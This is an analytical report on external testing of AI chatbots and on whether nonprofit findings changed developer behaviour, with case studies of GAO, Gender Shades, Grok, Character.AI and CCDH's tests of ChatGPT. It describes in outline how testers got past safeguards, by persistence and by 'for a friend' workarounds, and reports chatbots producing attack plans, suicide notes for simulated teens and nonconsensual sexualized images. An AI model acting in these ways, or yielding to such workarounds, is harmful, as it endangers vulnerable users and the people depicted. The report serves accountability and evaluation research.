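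GAO ran only four tests, one for each platform. Kevin Walsh, who directs its technology and cybersecurity audits, said they were not a statistically significant sample, as Lichtenberg reported in *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks* (2026). If every attempt had the same chance of success, four successes out of four would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 47%, at 95% confidence (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). For any one platform, one success in one attempt is compatible with a rate as low as 5%. The tests show that each platform could produce such a plan in spring 2026, but not how often an attacker would succeed or which platform is safest.

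The results look different when counted by prompt instead of by test. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that one company reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts. By the company's count, a third of the replies were harmless, a third were refusals, and others steered the tester towards something less harmful. Walsh replied that GAO had still got the information it wanted. For this kind of harm, whether the tester got the information is the better measure, because an attacker needs only one complete plan, however many prompts are refused.

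The result also depends on the tester's persistence. Only 4 of the McGill audit's 60 short automated attacks on Claude's app succeeded, whereas GAO's staff succeeded in their only test of Claude. GAO's staff had hours for the test, sought different content and may have tested a different version of the model.

GAO called a plan "viable" if a person would probably be able to carry it out, and it did not test every step. GAO staff who visited the sites found mistakes in the plans. One platform had put roads in the wrong places, and at another site high walls would have made the targets hard to see, as Mascaro reported in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). Such errors might delay an attacker or expose one to the police, but someone who visited the site first could correct them.

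It is harder to tell how much the chatbots added. GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, but says the chatbots combined it into plans within hours rather than weeks or months. The companies objected that GAO had no control group, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026). They are right that the test did not measure the time saved, because nobody at GAO tried to write the same plans with only a search engine. A follow-up could give the same task to two groups of people without relevant training, only one of which has a chatbot. Experts who don't know which group wrote each plan could then judge the results.

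### The companies' answers

All four developers said in letters, which GAO printed, that they had improved their safeguards since the test. Google and OpenAI pointed out that GAO had used older models. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, but said it could not verify GAO's findings and objected to the comparison between models. The objection to the comparison is fair, since GAO tested two platforms with the bomb scenario and the other two with the grid scenario.

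The claim of improvement may well be true, but readers cannot check it. GAO kept its prompts secret for good reason, so only GAO, or someone it trusts with the prompts, can run the same test on the newer models. GAO did share its findings with companies that asked.

SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, complained that GAO had used a paid American account, a type the company treats as lower-risk and moderates differently. This is useful to know about Grok, but it is a weak defence because an attacker in the United States can also buy a subscription.

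GAO had no better access than a nonprofit would have had, since a consumer group could have bought the same account and typed the same prompts. But GAO's public status gave it safety and attention. A small charity that collected bomb plans would risk a visit from the police, and might struggle to get a bomb squad commander to read them. Four large companies gave GAO interviews and formal replies. Hassan, who is in line to chair the Senate's homeland security committee in January, plans to hold a hearing on AI safety early in the new Congress.

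However, GAO depends on politicians for its questions. Hassan, who favours blocking the release of models that lack adequate safeguards, asked how people could misuse AI, not how often safeguards work. That question was bound to produce alarming examples if any existed. A senator who opposed regulation might have asked GAO to include a control group. GAO made no recommendations. The report was dated October 16, but GAO released it on November 18, two weeks after the midterm elections. GAO's rules let the member of Congress who requested a report delay its publication by up to 30 days, so a requester can influence when the public learns of a finding, but not what GAO finds.

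### Who can lean on a public evaluator

Political influence over the US center is more direct. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House.

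The center was already in a weak position. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent institute is now also its acting director. By August, members of Congress were asking why the center had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of certain AI systems.

Critics fear the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence, and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center. It said Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and asked his science advisers for a report on risks, and that he would ensure continued American leadership.

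No public evidence shows that anyone at the White House has changed a test result. The two sources are anonymous and have left the government. The center stopped publishing before the reports of the new arrangement appeared, so the arrangement may not be why it stopped. But outsiders would be unlikely to notice a changed result, because the center no longer publishes.

Some political control over a public evaluator is proper. Voters choose a government partly to set priorities, and ministers may reasonably tell an institute to spend its time on cyberattacks. The UK government did something like this in February 2025, when it replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name and said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. People who suspect an AI system of discrimination now have to look elsewhere for a test, but the government announced the change publicly.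 It would be improper for a minister to ask an institute to soften a result. An informal reporting line is troubling because it leaves no record of which kind of request officials have made.

The choice of which models to test can also serve foreign policy. GovConExec reports that the US center described weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and warned that downloads of the models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. The center had a mandate to study foreign systems, and its results may be accurate. But readers can't tell whether foreign or domestic models are safer if they see only the government's tests of foreign ones.

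GAO has stronger protection from the president. Only Congress can remove its head, the comptroller general, who serves a single 15-year term. However, Congress also sets GAO's budget. In 2025, a month after GAO found that the administration had unlawfully withheld money for electric-vehicle chargers, a House committee proposed cutting that budget nearly in half, but Congress as a whole kept it level.

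### The unpublished testing framework

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. In September more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026). In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026).

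A White House official told Curi that the companies understand the framework. That may be enough to run the tests, but the coalition wants the public to understand it too. A government has good reason to keep test questions secret, because developers could train their models to pass and attackers could learn what the government worries about. Those reasons don't apply to who does the testing, which dangers they test for, or what happens if a model fails. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether officials treated two companies alike.

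### Whether elected government makes private evaluators unnecessary

Someone who trusts democratic government more than campaigners could argue as follows:

1. How much danger the public should accept from AI is a question for the public as a whole.
2. An elected government answers to the whole public, while a nonprofit answers to its donors or members at most.
3. A government can build a more capable evaluator than any nonprofit can.
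4. It will use that evaluator fairly, even when its own interests are at stake.
5. Private evaluators are therefore unnecessary, and may mislead people by competing with the official verdict.

The first two premises are largely right, but they concern decisions, such as whether to block a product. They do not justify stopping a nonprofit from telling voters what the product does, because voters need that information to judge the government's decision.

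Premise 3 is true of what governments could do, but not always of what they choose to pay for, as CAISSI's small budget shows.

The argument fails mainly on premise 4, because the state uses AI itself and so often has a stake in the result. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted 1,110 uses of AI at 11 federal agencies in 2024, up from 571 a year earlier. According to GovConExec, the government's purchasing agency has since added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to its approved list. If an official tester found that one of these products gave bad advice about benefits, it would embarrass the agency that had bought the product. Australia's government kept Robodebt running despite a warning from its own lawyers.

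A government may also own part of the industry. France's public investment bank has put money into Mistral, the country's leading developer, and France has a national institute for evaluating AI. The US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in 2025. In such cases, a harsh safety finding could cost the government money.

Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, was the largest donor to the campaign that returned Trump to office in 2024 and worked in the administration in 2025. An evaluator under White House control might be lenient with an ally's chatbot, or harsh with the chatbot of a company that had annoyed the president. GAO's random assignment and anonymous results guard against both, but customers can't use the results to learn which product to avoid.

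These conflicts are a reason to have a second evaluator whose budget and staff don't depend on the same people, even though none of them proves that an official finding is wrong.

Defenders of public evaluation can reasonably reply that civil society groups have neither a mandate nor a duty to be even-handed. A public body should treat similar companies alike, and in many countries a company can challenge unequal treatment in court. GAO follows published auditing standards and gave all four developers a chance to respond. A campaign group may test the same unpopular company every year and ignore its rivals, and nobody can order it to stop. Even if each of its findings is accurate, together they may give the public a distorted picture of the industry.

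A nonprofit can't give itself a mandate, but it can voluntarily take on part of this duty by testing every major product with the same prompts and publishing the companies' replies. Until it does, its results are poor evidence of how products compare.

Legislative watchdogs avoid some of the state's conflicts of interest because they don't run the agencies they examine. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March report on privacy with the same main title as the chatbot study, found gaps in the White House budget office's guidance to agencies on using AI. GAO has its own interest in the subject because it uses generative AI in its work, though it requires a person to review any AI-generated material that informs its reports. In June the Revolving Door Project, a nonprofit that scrutinizes the executive branch, drew on the privacy findings for *The U.S. Government Isn't Prepared To Protect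 Us From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The nonprofit was free to make a political accusation in its headline, while GAO had the standing to examine the government's guidance and recommend changes to it.

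## When nonprofit findings changed what developers did

When the US Government Accountability Office recommends a change to a federal agency, it later checks whether the agency made the change. Nobody keeps a similar record of how companies respond to nonprofits that test AI products. If a chatbot improves after a critical report, the nonprofit can claim credit, and the company can say it had already planned the improvement.

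### Five tests of influence

A claim that a finding influenced a developer should pass five tests:

1. The product changed, and the company did more than promise a change.
2. The change came after the company learned of the finding.
3. The change concerned the fault that the evaluator had criticized.
4. It lasted longer than the news coverage.
5. The finding probably caused it.

Researchers can often check the first four by comparing dates and using a few test accounts. The fifth is harder to check because it depends on what the developer would have done if nobody had published the finding. Developers update their products constantly, and a developer facing a bad report is often also facing lawsuits, new laws and angry users.

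Evidence of influence also varies in strength. The table starts with the weakest kind.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A company's statement | The company felt it had to respond | Whether the product changed at all |
| A visible change, such as a new setting or a withdrawn product | The company acted | Whether the action fixed the fault |
| A retest by the original method | Whether the fault became rarer | Whether it would have become rarer anyway |
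| A retest that includes products nobody had criticized | Whether the criticized product improved more than others | Other differences between the companies |

Suppose a chatbot's failure rate falls from 40% to 25% in the six months after a critical report, while the failure rate of a rival not covered by the report falls from 38% to 30%. The rival's drop suggests that general progress accounts for roughly 8 percentage points of improvement. The report might then explain only the other 7 points of the first chatbot's 15-point drop.

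### Gender Shades and its retest

The strongest evidence comes from *Gender Shades* (2018), an audit of software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is male or female. Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which calls its software Face++. The usual test photographs showed mostly lighter-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. A dermatologist helped classify the members' skin tone.

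The products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but 20.8% to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Microsoft's overall error rate was about 6%, so a company that looked only at its average would have missed most of this gap.

In August 2018, Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji of the University of Toronto tested the companies' updated products on the same photographs. They also tested software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. They published the results as *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

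| Company | Named in the first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Overall error, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4% | 8.7% |

The collection includes about 270 darker-skinned women, so chance could move these error rates by a few points but could not lower them by 18 to 30 points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, still had error rates similar to those of the named companies before the audit. If the whole industry had been improving at the same pace, Amazon and Kairos should have done better.

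Nobody measured Amazon and Kairos in 2017, which weakens the comparison. Amazon could have started at 60% and improved as much as Megvii did. That seems unlikely, given how the other three started, but only an earlier measurement could have ruled it out. The named companies also knew which photographs the auditors had used, or could build a similar set, and may have tuned their software to that kind of portrait. A fresh set of faces in poor light would have been a harder test.

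IBM's result shows why a company's statement belongs at the bottom of the ranking. IBM announced a new version in February 2018 and, using photographs it had gathered itself, measured an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women. The outside retest found 17%. IBM had improved the system, but by much less than it had reported.

Companies also made further changes after the news coverage faded. IBM left the general face-recognition business in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the feature that guessed gender. The audit can explain these decisions only in part, because much else had happened by then, including widespread protests over policing. Amazon disputed the retest when it appeared and did not stop selling face recognition to the police until June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd.

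Gender Shades passes all five tests better than any later case. Academics carried it out, and one of them worked for a company being audited. Advocacy groups have seldom had the chance to copy its design. Most test a product once, publish the result and move on to the next product.

### The teddy bear that came back

A consumer group, the US PIRG Education Fund, had a much faster effect in November 2025. It had tested AI toys for *Trouble in Toyland*, its annual toy safety report. One was Kumma, a teddy bear made by FoloToy of Singapore, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o to talk to children. Kumma told testers where to find knives and how to light a match, and discussed sexual fetishes in detail. Its safeguards weakened as conversations grew longer.

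Within days, FoloToy suspended sales and announced a safety review, and OpenAI cut off the company's access to its models for breaking OpenAI's rules. FoloToy was selling the bear again before the end of the month, saying it had spent a week testing the product and strengthening its safeguards.

There is little doubt that PIRG's report caused the suspension. FoloToy acted almost at once, in direct response to the report, and no lawsuit or new law offers another explanation. But the suspension did not last, and ended while newspapers were still writing about it. Any lasting effect has to be in the bear's behaviour, and FoloToy's announcement is only the company's own account of that. To check the repair, a tester would need to repeat PIRG's questions in conversations at least as long as the originals, since a short chat could miss the fault.

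The size of the company probably mattered. FoloToy depended on parents' trust for its sales and on one supplier, OpenAI, for the bear's conversation. OpenAI could stop the product from working, which PIRG could not do, and nobody has the same kind of power over OpenAI.

### Grok's images and X's restrictions

More evaluators were involved in the case of X's Grok, and many more things besides their findings could have influenced the company. Grok's image generation and editing became available to all users in December 2025, according to a lawsuit by Virginia described in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). Users found that Grok would undress people in photographs on request and post the results publicly on X.

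AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates algorithms, published the first of its two measurements, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), on January 5, 2026. It covered 50,000 requests to Grok and 20,000 images Grok had posted between December 25 and January 1. People in minimal attire appeared in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people seemed to be women. An AI model classified 2% of the images as showing someone aged 18 or younger.

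X limited image generation to paying subscribers on January 9. On January 14 it announced a wider restriction on putting real people in revealing clothes. AI Forensics measured again and reported in *Grok Unleashed Updated* (2026) that images of people in minimal attire had fallen from around half of the sample to below 10% by January 13 and 14.

The paid-only limit can't easily explain this fall. Verified users had made 22% of the images before January 9 and made virtually all of them afterwards, so the limit probably cut the number of images sharply. But if paying users wanted the same kinds of picture as everyone else, about half of the remaining images would still have shown people in minimal attire. AI Forensics thinks the fall suggests that X had added safeguards to the tool, which is plausible, but users may instead have stopped asking for such images. A sample of images that users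 happened to request can't show which explanation is right. Sending Grok the same list of requests before and after the change would have shown this.

The change was also incomplete. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that Grok's own website and app could still generate far more explicit images than Grok produced on X. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) adds that non-subscribers could still edit images after X announced the limit. AI Forensics concluded that X had "monetized" the restriction instead of removing the capability.

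The most widely quoted estimate, that Grok posted about 3 million sexualized images between December 29 and January 8, came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH). CCDH extrapolated it from a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok posted in that period, using AI to help classify them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 images in the sample, or 65%, were sexualized.

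The sample also contained 101 sexualized images of children, from which CCDH estimated a total of about 23,000. Because the sample had so few of these images, chance alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age from a picture could widen it. Even 19,000 would be appalling, and the estimate is good evidence of scale.

CCDH's estimate of how many sexualized deepfakes Grok generated is poor evidence of influence, because X had announced both restrictions before CCDH published it. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) dates the publication to January 22. The estimate may still have increased the pressure for further action.

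AI Forensics published early enough to have influenced X, but X already knew about the problem. On January 3, two days before the first report, Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, quoted a post from Grok's account saying it had "identified lapses in safeguards" and was urgently fixing them. An AI model writes posts for that account, so it may not be a reliable source for the company's plans, but the women in the pictures had been complaining publicly for days. The detection company Copyleaks had also found roughly one nonconsensual sexualized image a minute in the images it observed on December 31, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*.

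Governments were also acting. OPB describes the paid-only limit as a response to a backlash that included temporary bans in Malaysia and Indonesia and investigations elsewhere. But the two bans came a day or two after that limit, so they could have influenced only the wider restriction of January 14. Unlike a percentage published by a nonprofit, a ban immediately deprives a company of users. The dates support, at most, the conclusion that AI Forensics contributed to the pressure on X and then gave the public its best evidence of how far X had responded.

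### Character.AI and the lawsuits

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, and many of its users were teenagers. On October 29, 2025, the company announced one of the largest changes an AI company has made for children. It would end open-ended chats for everyone under 18 by November 25 and limit their daily chat time until then.

Nonprofits had asked for a similar measure. In September 2025, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, two children's safety campaign groups, reported on 50 hours of chatbot conversations that adults had held using accounts registered to children. They counted 669 harmful interactions, some of them sexual, at an average of about one every four and a half minutes. Earlier that year, Common Sense Media had advised that nobody under 18 should use AI companions. Other events also preceded the company's decision.

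| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | The mother of a 14-year-old who had died by suicide sues Character.AI |
| April 2025 | Common Sense Media calls AI companions unsafe for minors |
| May 2025 | A federal judge lets most of the mother's case proceed |
| September 2025 | The two campaign groups publish their test, more families sue, and the Federal Trade Commission demands information from the company |
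| October 13, 2025 | California adopts a law on companion chatbots |
| October 28, 2025 | US senators propose a ban on AI companions for minors |
| October 29, 2025 | Character.AI announces its limits |

The company cited news reports and questions from regulators. This is some evidence of nonprofit influence, since nonprofit tests had supplied part of the news. But the company faced several lawsuits over children's deaths, so it had a strong reason to describe its decision as a response to public debate and avoid suggesting that its product was dangerous.

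The lawsuits alone could have led Character.AI to make the change. Each new teenage user could lead to another claim for damages, and the judge's decision in May had made such claims more likely to reach a jury. But the nonprofits' tests might have affected the form of the change. Character.AI had already given teenagers a separate model with more filters, and the 669 harmful interactions made it harder to argue that one more filter would solve the problem. Finding out which consideration mattered most would require the company's internal messages from October 2025.

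Character.AI's limits therefore pass the first three tests and leave the fifth unresolved. Whether they pass the fourth depends on enforcement, because a ban on minors does little if a 13-year-old can register as an adult.

### "Fake Friend" and OpenAI's teen protections

In August 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* reported a two-part test of ChatGPT. In the first part, researchers registered three accounts as 13-year-olds: Bridget, who was suicidal; Sophie, who was fixated on losing weight; and Brad, who wanted to impress his friends with drink and drugs. They worked through 20 prepared prompts for each account in up to two hours of conversation. If ChatGPT refused, they said the request was for a friend or a presentation. They also took up some of the chatbot's suggestions. ChatGPT gave Bridget a suicide plan after 65 minutes and goodbye letters after 72.

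For the second part, they sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times to a version of GPT-4o through the API. One researcher marked each of the 1,200 replies, another checked the marks, and a third helped settle disagreements. They judged 638 replies, or 53%, harmful, meaning that the reply could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour. Nearly half of those offered follow-up, such as a more personal diet plan.

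The report also criticized OpenAI for not checking ages or asking for proof of a parent's consent. At that point, OpenAI had responded only with a statement that it was still refining how ChatGPT recognizes and responds to sensitive situations, according to Newser's *Watchdog Slams 'Ineffective' ChatGPT Guardrails for Teens*.

OpenAI then introduced parental controls in September 2025 and built on them with the teen mode in August 2026. A parent with a linked account can set quiet hours, for example. According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), the company may contact parents in rare cases where its system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm. These changes address part of what CCDH had criticized, and they have lasted more than a year.

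The cause is much less certain. On August 26, 2025, 20 days after CCDH published its report, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months. OpenAI announced the parental controls a week later. A death with thousands of messages as evidence would have put pressure on the company even without CCDH's test with simulated teenagers. But the test may have made it harder to present the Raine case as an isolated case, since Bridget's new account had obtained a suicide plan in just over an hour.

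In later tests, Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT had better crisis detection and age-aware responses, but that its alerts to parents often arrived more than 24 hours after the conversation. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute found that no alerts reached the parents linked to its new test accounts.

CCDH returned to the subject in November 2026 with *Safety Not Found*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) gives the main results, though it misnames the group as the Center for Countering Digital Harm. ChatGPT gave harmful responses to simulated children 41% of the time, and 82% when testers used simple workarounds. It almost never alerted a parent when a child appeared to be in crisis. It also wrote another "final goodbye" letter for a 13-year-old.

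### Whether 53% and 41% are comparable

The two headline figures do not support the conclusion that there was a fall of 12 percentage points, or that OpenAI's new protections or CCDH brought about an improvement.

| | 2025, through the API | 2025, in the chat window | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent user | Nobody in particular | Three 13-year-olds | Simulated children |
| Product | GPT-4o without the app's protections | ChatGPT with GPT-4o | ChatGPT with teen protections |
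| What the percentage counts | Replies, out of 1,200 | Prompts that led to harm, out of 60 | Responses |
| Without workarounds | 53% | Not reported separately | 41% |
| With workarounds | Not tested | 75% | 82% |

The 53% came through the API, which doesn't identify a user as 13, while the 41% describes how ChatGPT treats users who appear to be children. The drop could reflect the age setting, a newer model, the app's filters or different questions. The closest match for the new figure of 82% is the 75% from the 2025 chats, in which testers also used workarounds. That comparison suggests that ChatGPT got worse but doesn't establish it, because 75% of 60 prompts has a margin of error of about 11 points.

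In 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate got harmful replies from ChatGPT to 45 of 60 prompts in the chat window. Through the API, only 36 of the prompts produced a harmful reply at least once. The Center suggested that hidden instructions in the app might explain the gap by making ChatGPT more compliant. A simpler explanation is that the testers used workarounds only in the chat window.

The 53% also depends heavily on the choice of prompts. All 638 harmful replies came from those 36 prompts, which produced a harmful reply in 89% of attempts on average. The other 24 never did in 20 attempts each. Repeating the prompts therefore added little information, and the 1,200 replies are worth not much more than 60 independent observations. If CCDH had tested the same model on the same day with a second list of 60 similar prompts, the two results could easily have differed by as much as 15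 points, so a fall of 12 points could be due to the choice of prompts alone.

Another CCDH test supports this. In October 2025, CCDH compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o on 120 prompts, and Quinn reported the results for the news site DIGIT. GPT-4o gave 52 harmful responses, or 43%, 10 points below its figure in "Fake Friend". GPT-5 gave 63, or 53%. MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025) describes this as significantly more, but if the responses were independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time.

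CCDH made a proper retest possible by publishing all 60 prompts from 2025. KIRO 7's *Tech Talk* reports that a Seattle radio newsroom ran its own test after the report came out and confirmed some of the claims. Anyone could now send each prompt to ChatGPT 20 times without workarounds, first from accounts in teen mode and then from adult accounts. The difference in results would show what teen mode adds, but not how today's ChatGPT compares with the 2025 version.

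The finding on parental alerts does not depend on a comparison with "Fake Friend", which CCDH published before OpenAI introduced the feature. OpenAI promised alerts, and two organizations have now reported that the alerts mostly failed to arrive. If CCDH also used new accounts, its result could have the same weaknesses as the institute's, including accounts that had not been linked for long enough. Still, OpenAI could answer both reports by publishing how many alerts it sends and how quickly.

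The change in ChatGPT was incomplete. OpenAI added features that critics had asked for and has kept them, but ChatGPT can still give simulated teenagers a goodbye letter. CCDH's standard is that safeguards must not "fail even once", which no chatbot could meet and no finite test could confirm. A group that wants to know whether it has influenced a company needs a standard that allows for partial success, such as a lower failure rate on the same prompts.

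### How a finding reaches a product

A nonprofit can't change a developer's product itself, so it has to rely on people with influence over the company to act on its findings. The cases show several such people doing so.

Nonprofits usually put pressure on developers first through the press, and for a small company that is sometimes enough. FoloToy acted within days of bad publicity. Journalists can also add evidence. KIRO's newsroom ran its own test, and Wired worked with AI Forensics on Grok's website. But coverage fades, and a company as large as OpenAI can withstand a week of bad publicity. Journalists also prefer a startling number to a careful one, which rewards groups for publishing a figure like 82% and leaving the methods to an appendix.

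Business customers can put more lasting pressure on developers because they can take their money elsewhere. IBM, Microsoft and Megvii sold face analysis to other companies, and a published table of error rates made it easy for buyers to choose between them. This may be one reason all three improved so quickly, though the retest did not measure whether any customer had complained. X's claim that CCDH's reports cost it millions of dollars in advertising is unusual evidence of this pressure because X had no wish to praise CCDH. Suppliers can also apply pressure, as OpenAI did when it stopped supplying FoloToy.

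Comparative tests are especially useful to customers. When CCDH and CNN tested ten chatbots, only Claude "reliably discouraged" people who said they were planning violence, Engadget reported. A school choosing a chatbot can act on a result like that, but it can't learn from a report on one product whether the alternatives are any better.

Courts are slower, but they can order a company to change and to hand over internal documents. On November 17, 2026, Oregon sued OpenAI for at least $2.035 billion under its consumer protection law. The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026) cites "multiple studies" in which ChatGPT exposed children to harmful messages and wrote suicide notes. The suicide notes were among the best-known results of "Fake Friend", and CCDH says this research is helping Oregon's case.

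Studies may matter more in Oregon's case than in a family's lawsuit. Dan Rayfield, the attorney general, said that no specific incident in Oregon had led to the lawsuit, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). Oregon accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe for children. To decide that, a court has to compare what OpenAI promised with how ChatGPT behaves, and a test with simulated teenagers is direct evidence of that behavior. Oregon also alleges that the teen mode's safeguards are easy to bypass and that the mode failed to alert parents. The Youth AI Safety Institute had reported similar problems six weeks earlier.

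OpenAI's lawyers will have good reason to question "Fake Friend". It tested a model most people no longer use, most of the replies came through the API, and nobody knows how many real teenagers in Oregon received similar replies. But Oregon also alleges that OpenAI knew about the danger, and the report's age helps support that claim. OpenAI had seen the results by August 2025, so it can hardly say it learned of such failures only from the lawsuit.

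Oregon is one of at least ten states that have sued OpenAI this year. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight suits that states filed on October 14, with large identical passages, after one by Florida in June. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. Private plaintiffs filed five more suits in the week of October 14. If OpenAI now strengthens its alerts, it will be nearly impossible to tell whether a nonprofit's test, a state's complaint or a grieving family prompted the change. A nonprofit that supplies evidence to a lawsuit may therefore gain influence that it cannot measure.

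Regulators can act without waiting for a trial, and governments can block a product quickly, as Malaysia and Indonesia did. CCDH urged EU regulators to act on its GPT-5 results under the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. Regulators often want more than a nonprofit can give them, such as proof that a failure is common among real users. A good outside test can still help them decide which company to question and what to ask for. The Federal Trade Commission could demand Character.AI's internal records, while the campaign groups had only their transcripts.

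Influence through staff is the hardest to observe, because an employee who already worries about a product can use an outside finding to win an internal argument without anyone outside the company hearing about it. Sometimes staff object publicly. In 2018, after the American Civil Liberties Union revealed that Amazon was selling face recognition to the police, Amazon employees asked their chief executive to stop the sales, but the company continued them for two more years. Staff can also provide evidence that a test cannot, such as what a company knew. Bernard and Hendrix note that the states rely on whistleblowers to argue that OpenAI knew of the dangers.

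### How often findings change nothing

In all of these cases, something happened afterwards. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, looked at the wider field and found that only some audits lead to accountability. They collected 341 academic audit studies published from 2018 to 2022 and examined audits by journalists, civil society groups, regulators, law firms and consultants. They looked for results such as a redesigned product, a recall, a change in company policy, or a new law or ban, and described these as fairly uncommon.

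They count a study as an audit only if someone independent of the system's builders evaluates a specific target against stated expectations to hold somebody to account. This excludes papers that measure fairness in general and name no product. It also makes their finding that audits often had no consequences more striking, because these studies were meant to have them.

Birhane and colleagues connect an audit's effect to its design, its methods and the institution behind it, and they treat communication and advocacy as a stage of the audit. Gender Shades fits this account. It named three companies, gave each an easily understood number and told them the results before publication, and a campaign publicized the results well beyond computer science. IBM would have had less reason to act quickly if the audit had not named it. Raji co-wrote both the retest and this review, so the review isn't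 an entirely independent endorsement of the approach.

The review can't provide a success rate for today's chatbot tests. Its academic sample ends in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and leaves out several kinds of journal. It also relies on published accounts, and people seldom publish their failures to influence a company. A nonprofit that wrote to a developer, got no reply and saw no change has little to report to its donors. Companies have a reason to keep quiet about the successes, since admitting that a report made them change a product could help people sue them.

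A few failures to influence developers become public, usually because the evaluator publicizes the company's lack of response. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes what happened when the group reported harmful replies to the company. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, writes that X blocked research by AlgorithmWatch, a German nonprofit, into sexualized images on the platform that went well beyond Grok. The block kept AlgorithmWatch from producing findings that might have influenced X.

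When failures go unreported, nonprofit groups look more influential than they are. Suppose 50 groups each report a fault in a chatbot, and each fault has a 10% chance of being fixed in any given month for unrelated reasons. About five groups would see a fix within a month of publication even if no developer read their findings. If only those five reported the outcome, every case on record would look like a success.

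Evaluators could correct this with little effort by stating exactly what change they want when they publish, and reporting six months later whether it happened. Including a comparison is harder. All ten chatbots in the test with CNN drew criticism, so retesting them could show improvement but not what caused it. Withholding half of the results would create a comparison group, but it would also keep parents from learning that a product is dangerous. Evaluators could instead add previously untested products to the retest, as Raji and Buolamwini did. A better option would be to test a few smaller products at the start and publish their results some weeks later.
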